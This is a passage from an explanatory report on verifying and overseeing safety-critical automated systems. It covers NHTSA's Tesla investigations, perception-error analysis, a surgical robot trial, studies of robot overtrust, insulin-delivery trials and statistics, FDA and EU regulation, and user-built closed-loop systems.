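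At that speed a robot can brake in less than a metre, so many of its errors end harmlessly. The same is true of a car at walking pace. Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature lets owners move their car short distances by phone. Some cars using it hit parked vehicles, garage doors and gates. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the investigation covered about 2.59 million vehicles and that nobody had reported an injury.

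Stopping is not always safe, though. A stationary car on a motorway is an obstacle, and a surgical robot that halts just after cutting an artery may leave the patient bleeding. Caution also reduces performance, as it did for the risk-gated controller in the simulated navigation task.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" is hard to specify

The requirement that glucose stay above 70 mg/dL compares one number with another, and a blood test can show whether a device has met it. A requirement that a robot or vehicle detect people is harder to check, because a camera delivers millions of brightness values and nobody has a formula for identifying which combinations of them are a person. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether it covers a reflection in a shop window, a photograph on the side of a bus, or a child behind a parked car with only one arm showing. Testers also need people to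 label the images, and these people can miss the same half-hidden child that the software misses.

The word "every" needs limits too, since no camera can show someone behind a wall. Engineers could test a narrower requirement, such as "In daylight, the software reports within half a second any person who is within 40 m and at least half visible." That requirement would not cover a child who is more than half hidden behind a car.

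Falsification tools can also use a clear margin from a glucose reading, but not from an image. They can use a network's confidence score instead, but that score is sometimes very high when the network is wrong.

Even with a good definition of a pedestrian, engineers have to connect what the camera records to what the vehicle does. Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" as an example. To verify that a vehicle follows this rule, engineers need to show that it perceives the pedestrian, decides to stop and carries out the stop. Each step is described in different terms, such as pixels, plans and forces on the wheels. Suppose tests show that the camera software finds 99 per cent of labelled pedestrians, and a proof shows that the planner always stops for a reported pedestrian. Both results can be correct, but they don't establish that the vehicle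 stops for every pedestrian.

### How perception errors enter a safety analysis

If an error has a known limit, engineers can turn it into a safety margin. A car at 50 km/h that reacts after half a second travels about 7 m before it brakes, and another 14 m under firm braking. To stop 3 m short of a pedestrian, it has to react at a distance of about 24 m. If the software can overestimate distances by up to 10 per cent, the car has to react when the estimated distance is 26 m. Reachability analysis can treat the distance error as one more disturbance.

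No margin helps if the software doesn't report the pedestrian at all, so the analysis also needs the probability of a miss. Suppose the software checks ten images a second and misses a given pedestrian in 10 per cent of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all five images of the half second would be

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. But low sun can hide the same person in every image. If this happens in 1 per cent of encounters, the chance of five misses in a row is at least 1 per cent, or 1,000 times higher. The average miss rate per image can still be 10 per cent, so a test that reports only this average can't distinguish the two cases. A constant sensor offset misled the glucose filter for the same reason.

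The software must also classify objects. Engineers record its errors in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the software reports each category for each true category. Suppose it reports 97 per cent of pedestrians correctly, 2 per cent as cyclists and 1 per cent as nothing. An overall accuracy score counts the last two as errors, but missing a pedestrian matters far more than reporting a cyclist, because the car will probably brake for a cyclist too. Engineers can use these percentages in a probabilistic model as *P*(*y* | *s*), the probability of a reading *y* given the true state *s*, which is the same term that updates a belief about glucose. The percentages change with distance, light and weather, so one table for all conditions would be misleading.

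A monitor can use the same model while the system is running. *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors for systems whose true state is hidden. One type tracks many possible states, calculates the probability that the system has failed, and raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a threshold. Another compares the expected loss from raising the alarm with the expected loss from carrying on. The researchers ran their monitor on a mobile robot as well as in simulation. But such a monitor can only recognise failures that its model includes, so if the model leaves out low sun, the monitor's estimate does not account for it.

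A car designed to brake at the slightest sign of an obstacle will also brake when nothing is there. NHTSA investigated complaints that Tesla cars slowed down suddenly at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead in their lane. It closed the case because there was little evidence of hazard to drivers, but noted that it had not concluded the cars were free of defects.

### What engineers still can't verify

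Leahy and colleagues' paper presents the shared view of a working group from industry, academia and government. It contains no experiments, but it identifies several problems that existing methods do not solve.

One difficulty is turning an overall safety goal into requirements for each part. The paper's example is a limit of one accident per million hours of daytime motorway driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, a fleet tested by driving alone would need about three million hours without an accident. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day would take more than eight years, and a software update during that time could make the earlier hours irrelevant. The public would share the road with unverified cars throughout. Engineers normally avoid such long tests by setting reliability targets for sensors, brakes and control software that together meet the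 overall goal. They lack a dependable way to derive such targets for software that interprets scenes and makes plans, or to check that the list of targets is complete.

Fallback behavior, or what a device does after detecting a fault, is another gap. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but the car's designers still have to decide whether it should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in easier conditions. Pump designers face a similar choice about how a pump should respond to a suspected blockage.

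Carmakers define the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day, as its operational design domain. Leahy and colleagues want comparable definitions for machines in less orderly places, such as homes, and methods to distinguish a machine that has left its permitted conditions from one whose model of those conditions is wrong. A car in unexpected fog might need to slow down and hand over control, while a car with a wrong model of dry roads needs new software.

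Some researchers say that verifying the decisions of opaque AI is an unsolved problem, partly because the systems are huge and assumptions about their data will very likely be wrong. A machine that keeps learning could in principle repeat its own tests after each change, but engineers would then have to verify the testing software too.

### A surgical robot on pig gallbladders

Leahy and colleagues call a robot on an assembly line automated rather than autonomous, because engineers control its surroundings strictly enough to predict all its decisions. An operating theatre is also controlled, but tissue differs from patient to patient.

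In 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and partner institutions published *SRT-H*, a test of a surgical robot that learned from human demonstrations. One network uses camera images to select the next instruction in ordinary language, which can be a step of the operation or a correction. A second network converts the instruction into instrument movements.

The robot worked on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had trained on. It had to clip the duct and the artery that connect to the gallbladder, then cut each one between the clips, a sequence of 17 steps. It completed the sequence all eight times without a person taking over the controls, although people changed its instruments. It often had to correct its own mistakes.

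The perfect score therefore measures only how each attempt ended, not how smoothly it went. Self-correction helps when a gripper misses the tissue, because the robot can try again. But the robot can't undo a cut through the wrong duct, just as a pump can't take back insulin it has delivered. Judging the danger would require knowing how often the robot comes close to an irreversible error.

Eight successes are also too few to rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed in 31 per cent of operations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing eight in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 300 operations, researchers would need about 900 operations without a failure.

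Living tissue is harder to work on because it bleeds and moves as the patient breathes, and inflammation can make the duct and artery difficult to tell apart. The robot performed only part of the operation, which also includes separating the gallbladder from the liver. In a hospital, a surgeon would presumably supervise such a robot. The experiment did not test whether a surgeon who had watched hundreds of uneventful operations would notice when one began to go wrong.

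### Tesla drivers who had time to brake

Drivers already supervise machines this way on public roads. Tesla's Autopilot steers within the lane and adjusts speed to the traffic, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. In 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes.

According to NHTSA, in collisions with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, or more than 230 m at 105 km/h. A driver who looked up four seconds before impact could still have stopped on a dry road. Yet in eleven collisions with detailed data, no driver braked or steered away between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact, too late for a driver to do much.

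All the drivers in those eleven collisions had their hands on the wheel. The car's software used a measurement of the driver's hands to judge whether the driver was paying attention. It could not measure attention directly, just as an insulin device cannot directly measure food in the gut, so a driver could pass the check while looking elsewhere.

NHTSA's wider investigation covered 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency found a pattern of avoidable crashes involving hazards an attentive driver would have seen. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in 211 cases, which led to 14 deaths and 49 serious injuries. This pattern fits the complacency that psychologists found in laboratory tests. Without crash rates per kilometre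 for comparable drivers, these findings don't show whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot and promised a software update with stronger controls and warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that the old controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It opened a new inquiry the same day into whether the update worked.

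NHTSA had several reasons to doubt that Tesla's recall had fixed Autopilot. Carrier Management (2024) reports that drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) counts at least 20 crashes in updated cars. The crash count alone is weak evidence, because some crashes would happen even with a good remedy. NHTSA's test of the camera that watches the driver is more informative. Testers covered the camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began, which suggests that the update did not change their timing when the driver's face was hidden.

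By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99 per cent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the inquiry it opened, so the remedy remains unproven as of October 2026.

A separate investigation concerns how Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility. The system also requires a supervising driver, and *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* notes that it relies exclusively on cameras. Its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn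 the driver until immediately before impact. In each of the crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covers nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. Tesla later updated the warning software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that limitations in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that usually precedes a recall.

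The warning software has to assess the cameras from their own images. A radar could provide an independent check, as a fingerstick does for a glucose sensor, but Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. In July 2026 NHTSA was asking the company for records on that decision and on a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. These details come from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays reporting by the news site Electrek.

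Tesla is also removing the driver. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), these vehicles have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Because passengers can't brake, they can't become complacent about braking, but the vehicle has to detect on its own when its sensors miss something.

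### People who followed a robot that had already erred

Drivers and insulin users learn to trust a machine over weeks of good performance. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that had performed badly minutes earlier.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 26 participants to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It took an efficient route for 13 participants and a roundabout one for the other 13, entering the wrong room and driving in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back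 of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had used to come in.

That total leaves out four of the 30 participants. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and that another two stayed in the room. The groups were also small, so even if an earlier mistake deterred one person in five, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 people in the group would follow the robot.

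The team also tested 16 people in three variations where the robot appeared to have broken down or gave plainly bad directions. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that across all versions, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, three used the marked exit and two waited with the robot. In one variation, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them did not leave the way they had come in. This is the clearest sign of over-reliance in the experiment, but the group was small.

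In the main test, the robot pointed to another exit when the familiar hallway was full of smoke. Participants could reasonably have thought it had information they didn't, so following it was not obviously a mistake. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, reports that few participants noticed the exit sign and that the emergency received low scores for realism. Most participants were students, and some may have followed the robot because they were taking part in an experiment.

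Results from virtual experiments have varied more. In one experiment that Wagner (2021) reports in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, remote participants either had a robot that led them all the way to an exit or met robots that pointed and stayed behind. Some participants also saw a crowd run in the opposite direction.

| Earlier mistake by the robot | Crowd running the other way | Followed a leading robot | Followed pointing robots |
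|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 75% | 27% |
| yes | no | 60% | 19% |
| no | yes | 45% | 2% |
| yes | yes | under 12% | 3% |

Here an earlier mistake did reduce trust, but other people's behavior had a larger effect. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. That could explain why the results differed from those in the smoke-filled building, but so could the lack of a crowd there or the small groups. Wagner says physical experiments to check his team's virtual findings have had mixed results.

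Later studies support parts of the 2016 result. In a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner's slides summarise, 80 per cent of students opened a secure door for a robot that had an excuse to enter. Of 15 people who considered that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in anyway. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a real-world evacuation study in virtual reality and found similar exit choices, evacuation times and levels of trust, but it did not test how an earlier mistake affects people. No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment with a physical robot and smoke.

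In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a virtual test in which a robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting. In one group, the robot then switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice. The paper doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that participants in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot when it explained its directions, even if the explanation contained no useful information. Similarly, an insulin device that displays an explanation for each dose could increase trust without helping users recognise a wrong dose, so designers would need to test the display with incorrect doses as well as correct ones.

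## What trials, approval rules and incident reports can show

Proofs and simulations can't establish how an insulin device works in real bodies with real users, so regulators also rely on clinical trials before a device goes on sale and on incident reports afterwards.

### What a trial measures

Most AID trials report time in range, which comes from the glucose sensor, and glycated hemoglobin (HbA1c), which is measured in blood and reflects average glucose over about three months. The blood test matters because the same model of sensor often controls the doses and measures the result. If those sensors always read 10 per cent low, the device would keep true glucose too high while the recorded time in range looked good, but HbA1c would show the higher glucose.

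Trials also count cases of DKA and severe hypoglycemia, meaning low blood sugar that the person can't treat without help. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2023 review, warns that a study without a comparison group can't show how well a device works, and that trials differ too much in design and participants to be used to rank devices. Many trials are short. One meta-analysis in the review combined 17 trials that lasted between 12 hours and two weeks.

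### A 13-week trial of the iLet

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports a much longer test. Researchers at 16 US centres randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet, which doesn't need carbohydrate counts, and 107 to keep their usual insulin treatment and use a glucose sensor. About 30 per cent of this standard-care group already had a hybrid closed loop, so the iLet was compared with stronger treatment than injections alone.

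| Result | iLet | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range before the trial | 51% | 51% |
| Time in range during the trial | 65% | 54% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL (median) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| HbA1c at 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 10 events | 3 events |
| Severe hypoglycemia per 100 patient-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| DKA | 0 | 0 |

The iLet added 11 percentage points of time in range (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 13), or 2.6 hours a day, which is strong evidence of better average glucose control.

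The evidence on severe events is much weaker. The iLet group contributed only about 56 patient-years (a patient-year is one person observed for a year, or four people for three months each). Severe hypoglycemia was 1.6 times as frequent with the iLet, which Russell and colleagues report as no significant difference. But with 13 events in total, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 9, so the trial doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

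The total count of adverse events is even less useful for comparing the groups. It was 244 with the iLet and 10 with standard care, mainly because the researchers recorded failed infusion sets as adverse events only in the iLet group. That group had 214 episodes of high glucose, about one per person in three months, and the researchers attributed nearly all of them to failed infusion sets.

Only the iLet group received blood glucose meters, ketone meters and instructions for dealing with a failed infusion set. This support may have prevented some cases of DKA, so the zero in the table is a result for the device and the support together. A user who doesn't use the meters could face a higher risk.

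### The rule of three

A trial with no cases of DKA still allows for a real risk. If events occur independently at a rate of λ per patient-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* patient-years is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}.$$

If events occur at an average rate of λ per patient-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* patient-years falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 patient-years without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3 events per 100 patient-years. To show a rate below 1 per 1,000 patient-years, researchers would need about 3,000 event-free patient-years, or 12,000 people for 13 weeks each.

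The iLet trial recorded no DKA in 56 patient-years, which gives an upper limit of about 5.3 cases per 100 patient-years. The German registry study described earlier found about 1.7 cases per 100 patient-years among young closed-loop users. If the iLet had that rate, a trial of this size would have a 38 per cent chance of recording no cases.

A count of zero can easily change, as it did in an extension of the trial. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* reports that 90 people from the standard-care group used the iLet for 13 weeks, and one child developed DKA after an infusion set failed. Across the trial and its extension, that is one case in about 79 patient-years. With one event, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so the upper limit rises to 6 per 100 patient-years despite the additional data.

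Comparing two devices takes far more people. A trial would need roughly 17,000 people per group for 13 weeks, or about 4,300 patient-years per group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 1.0 and 1.7 cases per 100 patient-years.

A precise-looking rate can also come from a single event. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a trial published in 2025, randomly assigned 129 people to a MiniMed AID system for six months. It reports 1.82 cases of severe hypoglycemia per 100 patient-years in this group, which corresponds to about one case. This is not good evidence that the MiniMed is safer than the iLet, whose rate was ten times as high, because one more case would have doubled the MiniMed's rate and the two trials enrolled different people.

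### Combining trials

Researchers can pool trials to collect more events, but the result may still depend on only a few. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis among 519 young people in six trials, seven in groups using automated insulin delivery (AID) and one in a comparison group. The paper estimates that the rate with AID was 2.24 times the rate without it (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42).

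That interval looks too narrow for eight events. If both groups had the same number of patient-years, an exact calculation for a seven-to-one split would give an interval for the ratio of 0.9 to about 300. The excess is worth investigating, especially since the German registry also suggests one, but these trials don't settle the question.

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, found no consistent excess of diabetic ketoacidosis with automated insulin delivery. It attributes the cases to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed, rather than to the algorithm. This distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but the user depends on the whole system. If trust in the algorithm makes people slower to notice a failed infusion set, the algorithm contributes to the harm even when it calculates every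 dose correctly.

### What the FDA requires of glucose sensors

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, with the highest risks in Class III. (Its recall classes run the other way.) It places glucose sensors that can feed an AID system in Class II, on conditions set out in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). In a clinical study, the manufacturer has to compare sensor readings with laboratory blood measurements and show the following accuracy in adults:

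| Sensor reading | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | over 85% of readings within 15 mg/dL | over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | over 70% within 15 per cent | over 99% within 40 per cent |
| Above 180 mg/dL | over 80% within 15 per cent | over 99% within 40 per cent |

The lower end of the confidence interval has to exceed each limit, so a small study that just reaches 85 per cent fails. No sensor reading below 70 may coincide with a blood glucose above 180, or the reverse. The rule also limits how often a sensor may show glucose rising when it is falling fast. The manufacturer must test common drugs and foods that could interfere with the sensor, show that data gaps do not disable connected devices, and run a usability study.

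An error within the wider limits can still cause low blood glucose. If the reference adult's true glucose is 110 mg/dL and the sensor shows 154, the reading is 40 per cent too high. A full correction to the target of 110 would be about 0.9 units of insulin, enough to lower true glucose to 66.

The limits also apply to all readings pooled together, so a few bad sensors can go unnoticed. Suppose one sensor in 200 always reads 50 per cent too high and the rest are accurate. Only 0.5 per cent of readings then have an error above 40 per cent, and the sensor model could still pass a large enough study. Someone who wears each sensor for ten days would get a bad one about every five and a half years on average, and the insulin device could act on its false readings for all ten days.

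An approval study tests sensors made before the product goes on sale, so the FDA also requires controls during manufacturing and at release. These controls can miss a fault, as the production-line defect behind the Libre 3 recall suggests.

### What the FDA requires of dosing controllers

Dosing software has its own rule, the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), which stems from the agency's 2019 decision on Control-IQ. "Interoperable" means the software can work with separately cleared sensors and pumps. A later manufacturer can usually get clearance by showing that its controller is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

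The manufacturer must provide clinical data from the people and situations the controller is meant for. It must also specify how accurate connected sensors and pumps need to be, show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with them, and trace every identified hazard to a tested safeguard. The label must report how often severe hypoglycemia and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) occurred in the clinical study.

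Unlike the sensor rule, the controller rule contains no numerical limits. It repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which leaves the required time in range and the acceptable rate of severe events to the agency's judgment. This flexibility makes sense for devices with different users, but it leaves outsiders no published threshold to check a controller against. The FDA can also require data collection after approval to look for rare harm. It might need to because, by the rule of three, a trial of n people that records no cases of a harm can only rule out rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

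The controller must also record its commands, malfunctions and alarms, and users' acknowledgements of those alarms. Investigators can use this record after an accident. It could also show whether users take longer to respond to alarms after a year than in their first month, although someone can acknowledge an alarm without fixing the problem.

The FDA still uses this rule. It cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the rule in December 2025 (FDA, 2025), and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) to Medtronic applies the rule to software that predicts low glucose. The larger changes concern sensors and manufacturing. In August 2026 the agency created a device type for sensors that measure both glucose and ketones, beginning with the *Libre Duo 10 Day Continuous Dual Glucose Ketone Monitoring System* (FDA, 2026). Ketone readings could help a closed loop detect a failed infusion site.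 A revised rule on manufacturers' quality systems took effect on February 2, 2026 (FDA, 2025).

Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1357* describes an implanted Eversense sensor that is approved for up to six months of wear, can send glucose readings to AID systems, and is meant to replace fingersticks for treatment decisions. A user who stops routine fingersticks may therefore be following the device's instructions.

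### Guidance on closed loops and software changes

In 2023 the FDA published guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. It covers topics such as fallback modes and testing. Its recommendations are not binding, unlike the sensor and controller rules.

When a device's software changes after clearance, the trial will have tested an earlier version. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application. The agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

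Such a plan could allow a manufacturer to retrain a dosing network on new data if the retrained network passes agreed tests. Those tests would have to include the patients and situations in which the new version is most likely to fail, because a good average can hide severe lows.

### How European law applies

According to James and colleagues, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts automated closed-loop insulin systems in Class III, its highest-risk class. The manufacturer must provide full technical documentation and clinical evidence for the specific device, and an independent notified body reviews the application. The EU and the United States define their classes differently, so the higher EU class number does not prove that the EU demands better evidence.

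The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's review, so a closed-loop system with a learned controller would probably qualify. A PID controller may fall outside the law, since the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Predictive controllers that adapt to the user are harder to classify.

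For high-risk systems, the law requires risk management, suitable training data, automatic records and human oversight. The design must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, but the law doesn't specify how a manufacturer should show that users are still alert after a year.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main European check on an AID system.

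### Why short human-factors tests miss complacency

The FDA requires a human-factors study before clearance, which tests whether people can use the device safely. Participants perform tasks such as changing an infusion set or responding to an alarm, while observers record mistakes and ask what caused them. The study can reveal a confusing screen or an alarm that people misunderstand.

The groups are small. The FDA's general guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If 5 per cent of users would make a certain mistake, the chance that none of 15 participants makes it is

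$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46.$$

Testing a larger group would reveal more of these mistakes, but participants would still know that someone is watching and expect something to happen. In the interviews described earlier, users often took several weeks at home to trust the device. A test that ends before then, however large, covers only people who do not yet trust it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose users catch 90 per cent of silent faults at first, and this share falls each week by 5 per cent of its current value. They would catch 81 per cent after two weeks, 46 per cent after 13 weeks and 24 per cent after six months. Even a 13-week trial like the iLet's would miss much of this decline. Regular contact with trial staff could also keep participants more alert than ordinary users.

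Researchers could follow new users for a year or more and compare over time how quickly they respond to alarms, replace failed infusion sets and confirm doubtful readings. Silent faults would still be hard to study because they trigger no alarm, and creating them on purpose could harm participants.

### Incident reports without a denominator

Once a device is on sale, far more people use it than in any trial, so reports of malfunctions and injuries can reveal faults that the trial was too small to find. But estimating risk from the number of reports also requires a measure of total use, such as how many people used the device and for how long.

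An FDA database shows 249 reports in 2024 and 1,506 in 2025 for a category of glucose sensors that are not meant to control insulin. The database does not give the number of users, so this sixfold increase does not show whether reports per user rose or fell. They would have tripled if use doubled, but fallen by about 40 per cent if use grew tenfold.

Reports also depend on whether people notice a fault and tell someone:

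reports = faults × share noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose one pump has 1,000 leaks a year and users notice 10 per cent of them, while another has 200 false blockage alarms a year and users notice 90 per cent. If users report half of what they notice, the first pump generates 50 reports and the second 90, although the first has five times as many faults. Incident reports therefore tend to underrepresent faults that users rarely notice.

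Even a detailed report may not establish the cause. The controller rule lists failure to report malfunctions and failure to find their root cause among these devices' risks. When the sensor, algorithm and pump come from different companies, each company may see only part of the evidence, so the FDA requires a plan for dividing up complaints and investigations.

Incident reports are better at showing that a type of fault exists than how often it happens. A cluster of similar reports can justify inspecting returned devices, and a confirmed defect can justify a recall before anyone knows the rate. To estimate the rate, researchers need a registry or study that follows a known group of users, including those who have no problems.

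### User-built systems and clinical responsibility

Some people build their own automated insulin delivery system by connecting a commercial sensor and pump to open-source software. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand started one of the first such projects, OpenAPS, in 2014. In Germany, 9.7 per cent of the 1,054 respondents to *Survey about do-it-yourself closed loop systems in the treatment of diabetes* (Herzog, Busch and colleagues, 2020) used a self-built system. The true share is probably much lower, because the researchers recruited through a diabetes magazine and online communities.

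James and colleagues overstate the case when they say that no formal evidence is generated for self-built systems. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of one open-source system for six months with weekly surveys. It found 51 severe lows, or 18.7 per 100 patient-years, and no confirmed DKA. These figures imply about 273 patient-years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit for DKA of 1.1 per 100 patient-years. This limit is tighter than the iLet trial could provide, but it depends on participants reporting their own emergencies.

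The same study reports 181 severe lows per 100 patient-years in the three months before people joined. Loop may have prevented many lows, but people may also have joined after an unusually bad period. The study had no comparison group to separate these explanations. It attributes only one of the 51 lows to Loop, but the cause is hard to judge when the user and the software both influence the dose.

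No manufacturer is responsible for a self-built system, which is the larger difference from a commercial one. If an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital with a self-built system, the staff may not know which software version is running or what the patient has changed. They are still responsible for the patient's care but have no authority over the software or its updates. James and colleagues add that it is legally unclear whether advising on such a system, or even documenting its use, counts as prescribing an unapproved device.

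Clinicians don't control the algorithms in either commercial or self-built insulin systems. Commercial algorithms are secret, while anyone can read the open-source code used in self-built systems. But a manufacturer has to document its versions, investigate complaints and correct defects, whereas a doctor has nobody to contact about a fault in a self-built system.

According to James and colleagues, national guidance differs on what clinicians should do when patients use unapproved devices. In Australia, clinicians should provide medical care but not technical support. In Canada, they should respect the patient's choice but steer them towards approved devices. In Britain, they are expected to support the patient without taking responsibility for the technology.

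James and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance when a patient may keep using their own system, who may change its settings, and when staff should switch the patient to hospital-managed insulin. Staff also need rules for confirming doubtful sensor readings with a blood test. These precautions make sense for commercial systems too, because a seriously ill patient can't supervise either kind.

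An organisation can also take on the missing responsibility. Tidepool, a US organisation, adapted the Loop algorithm, took charge of its documentation and updates, and received FDA clearance in 2023. In Vancouver, a clinic built and supported open-source systems for young patients, who could call someone who knew how their system worked. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (2026) found that their glucose results were similar to those with a commercial system. The study used existing records, and the number of patients with data varied between visits, so it can't show that the two systems are equally safe.
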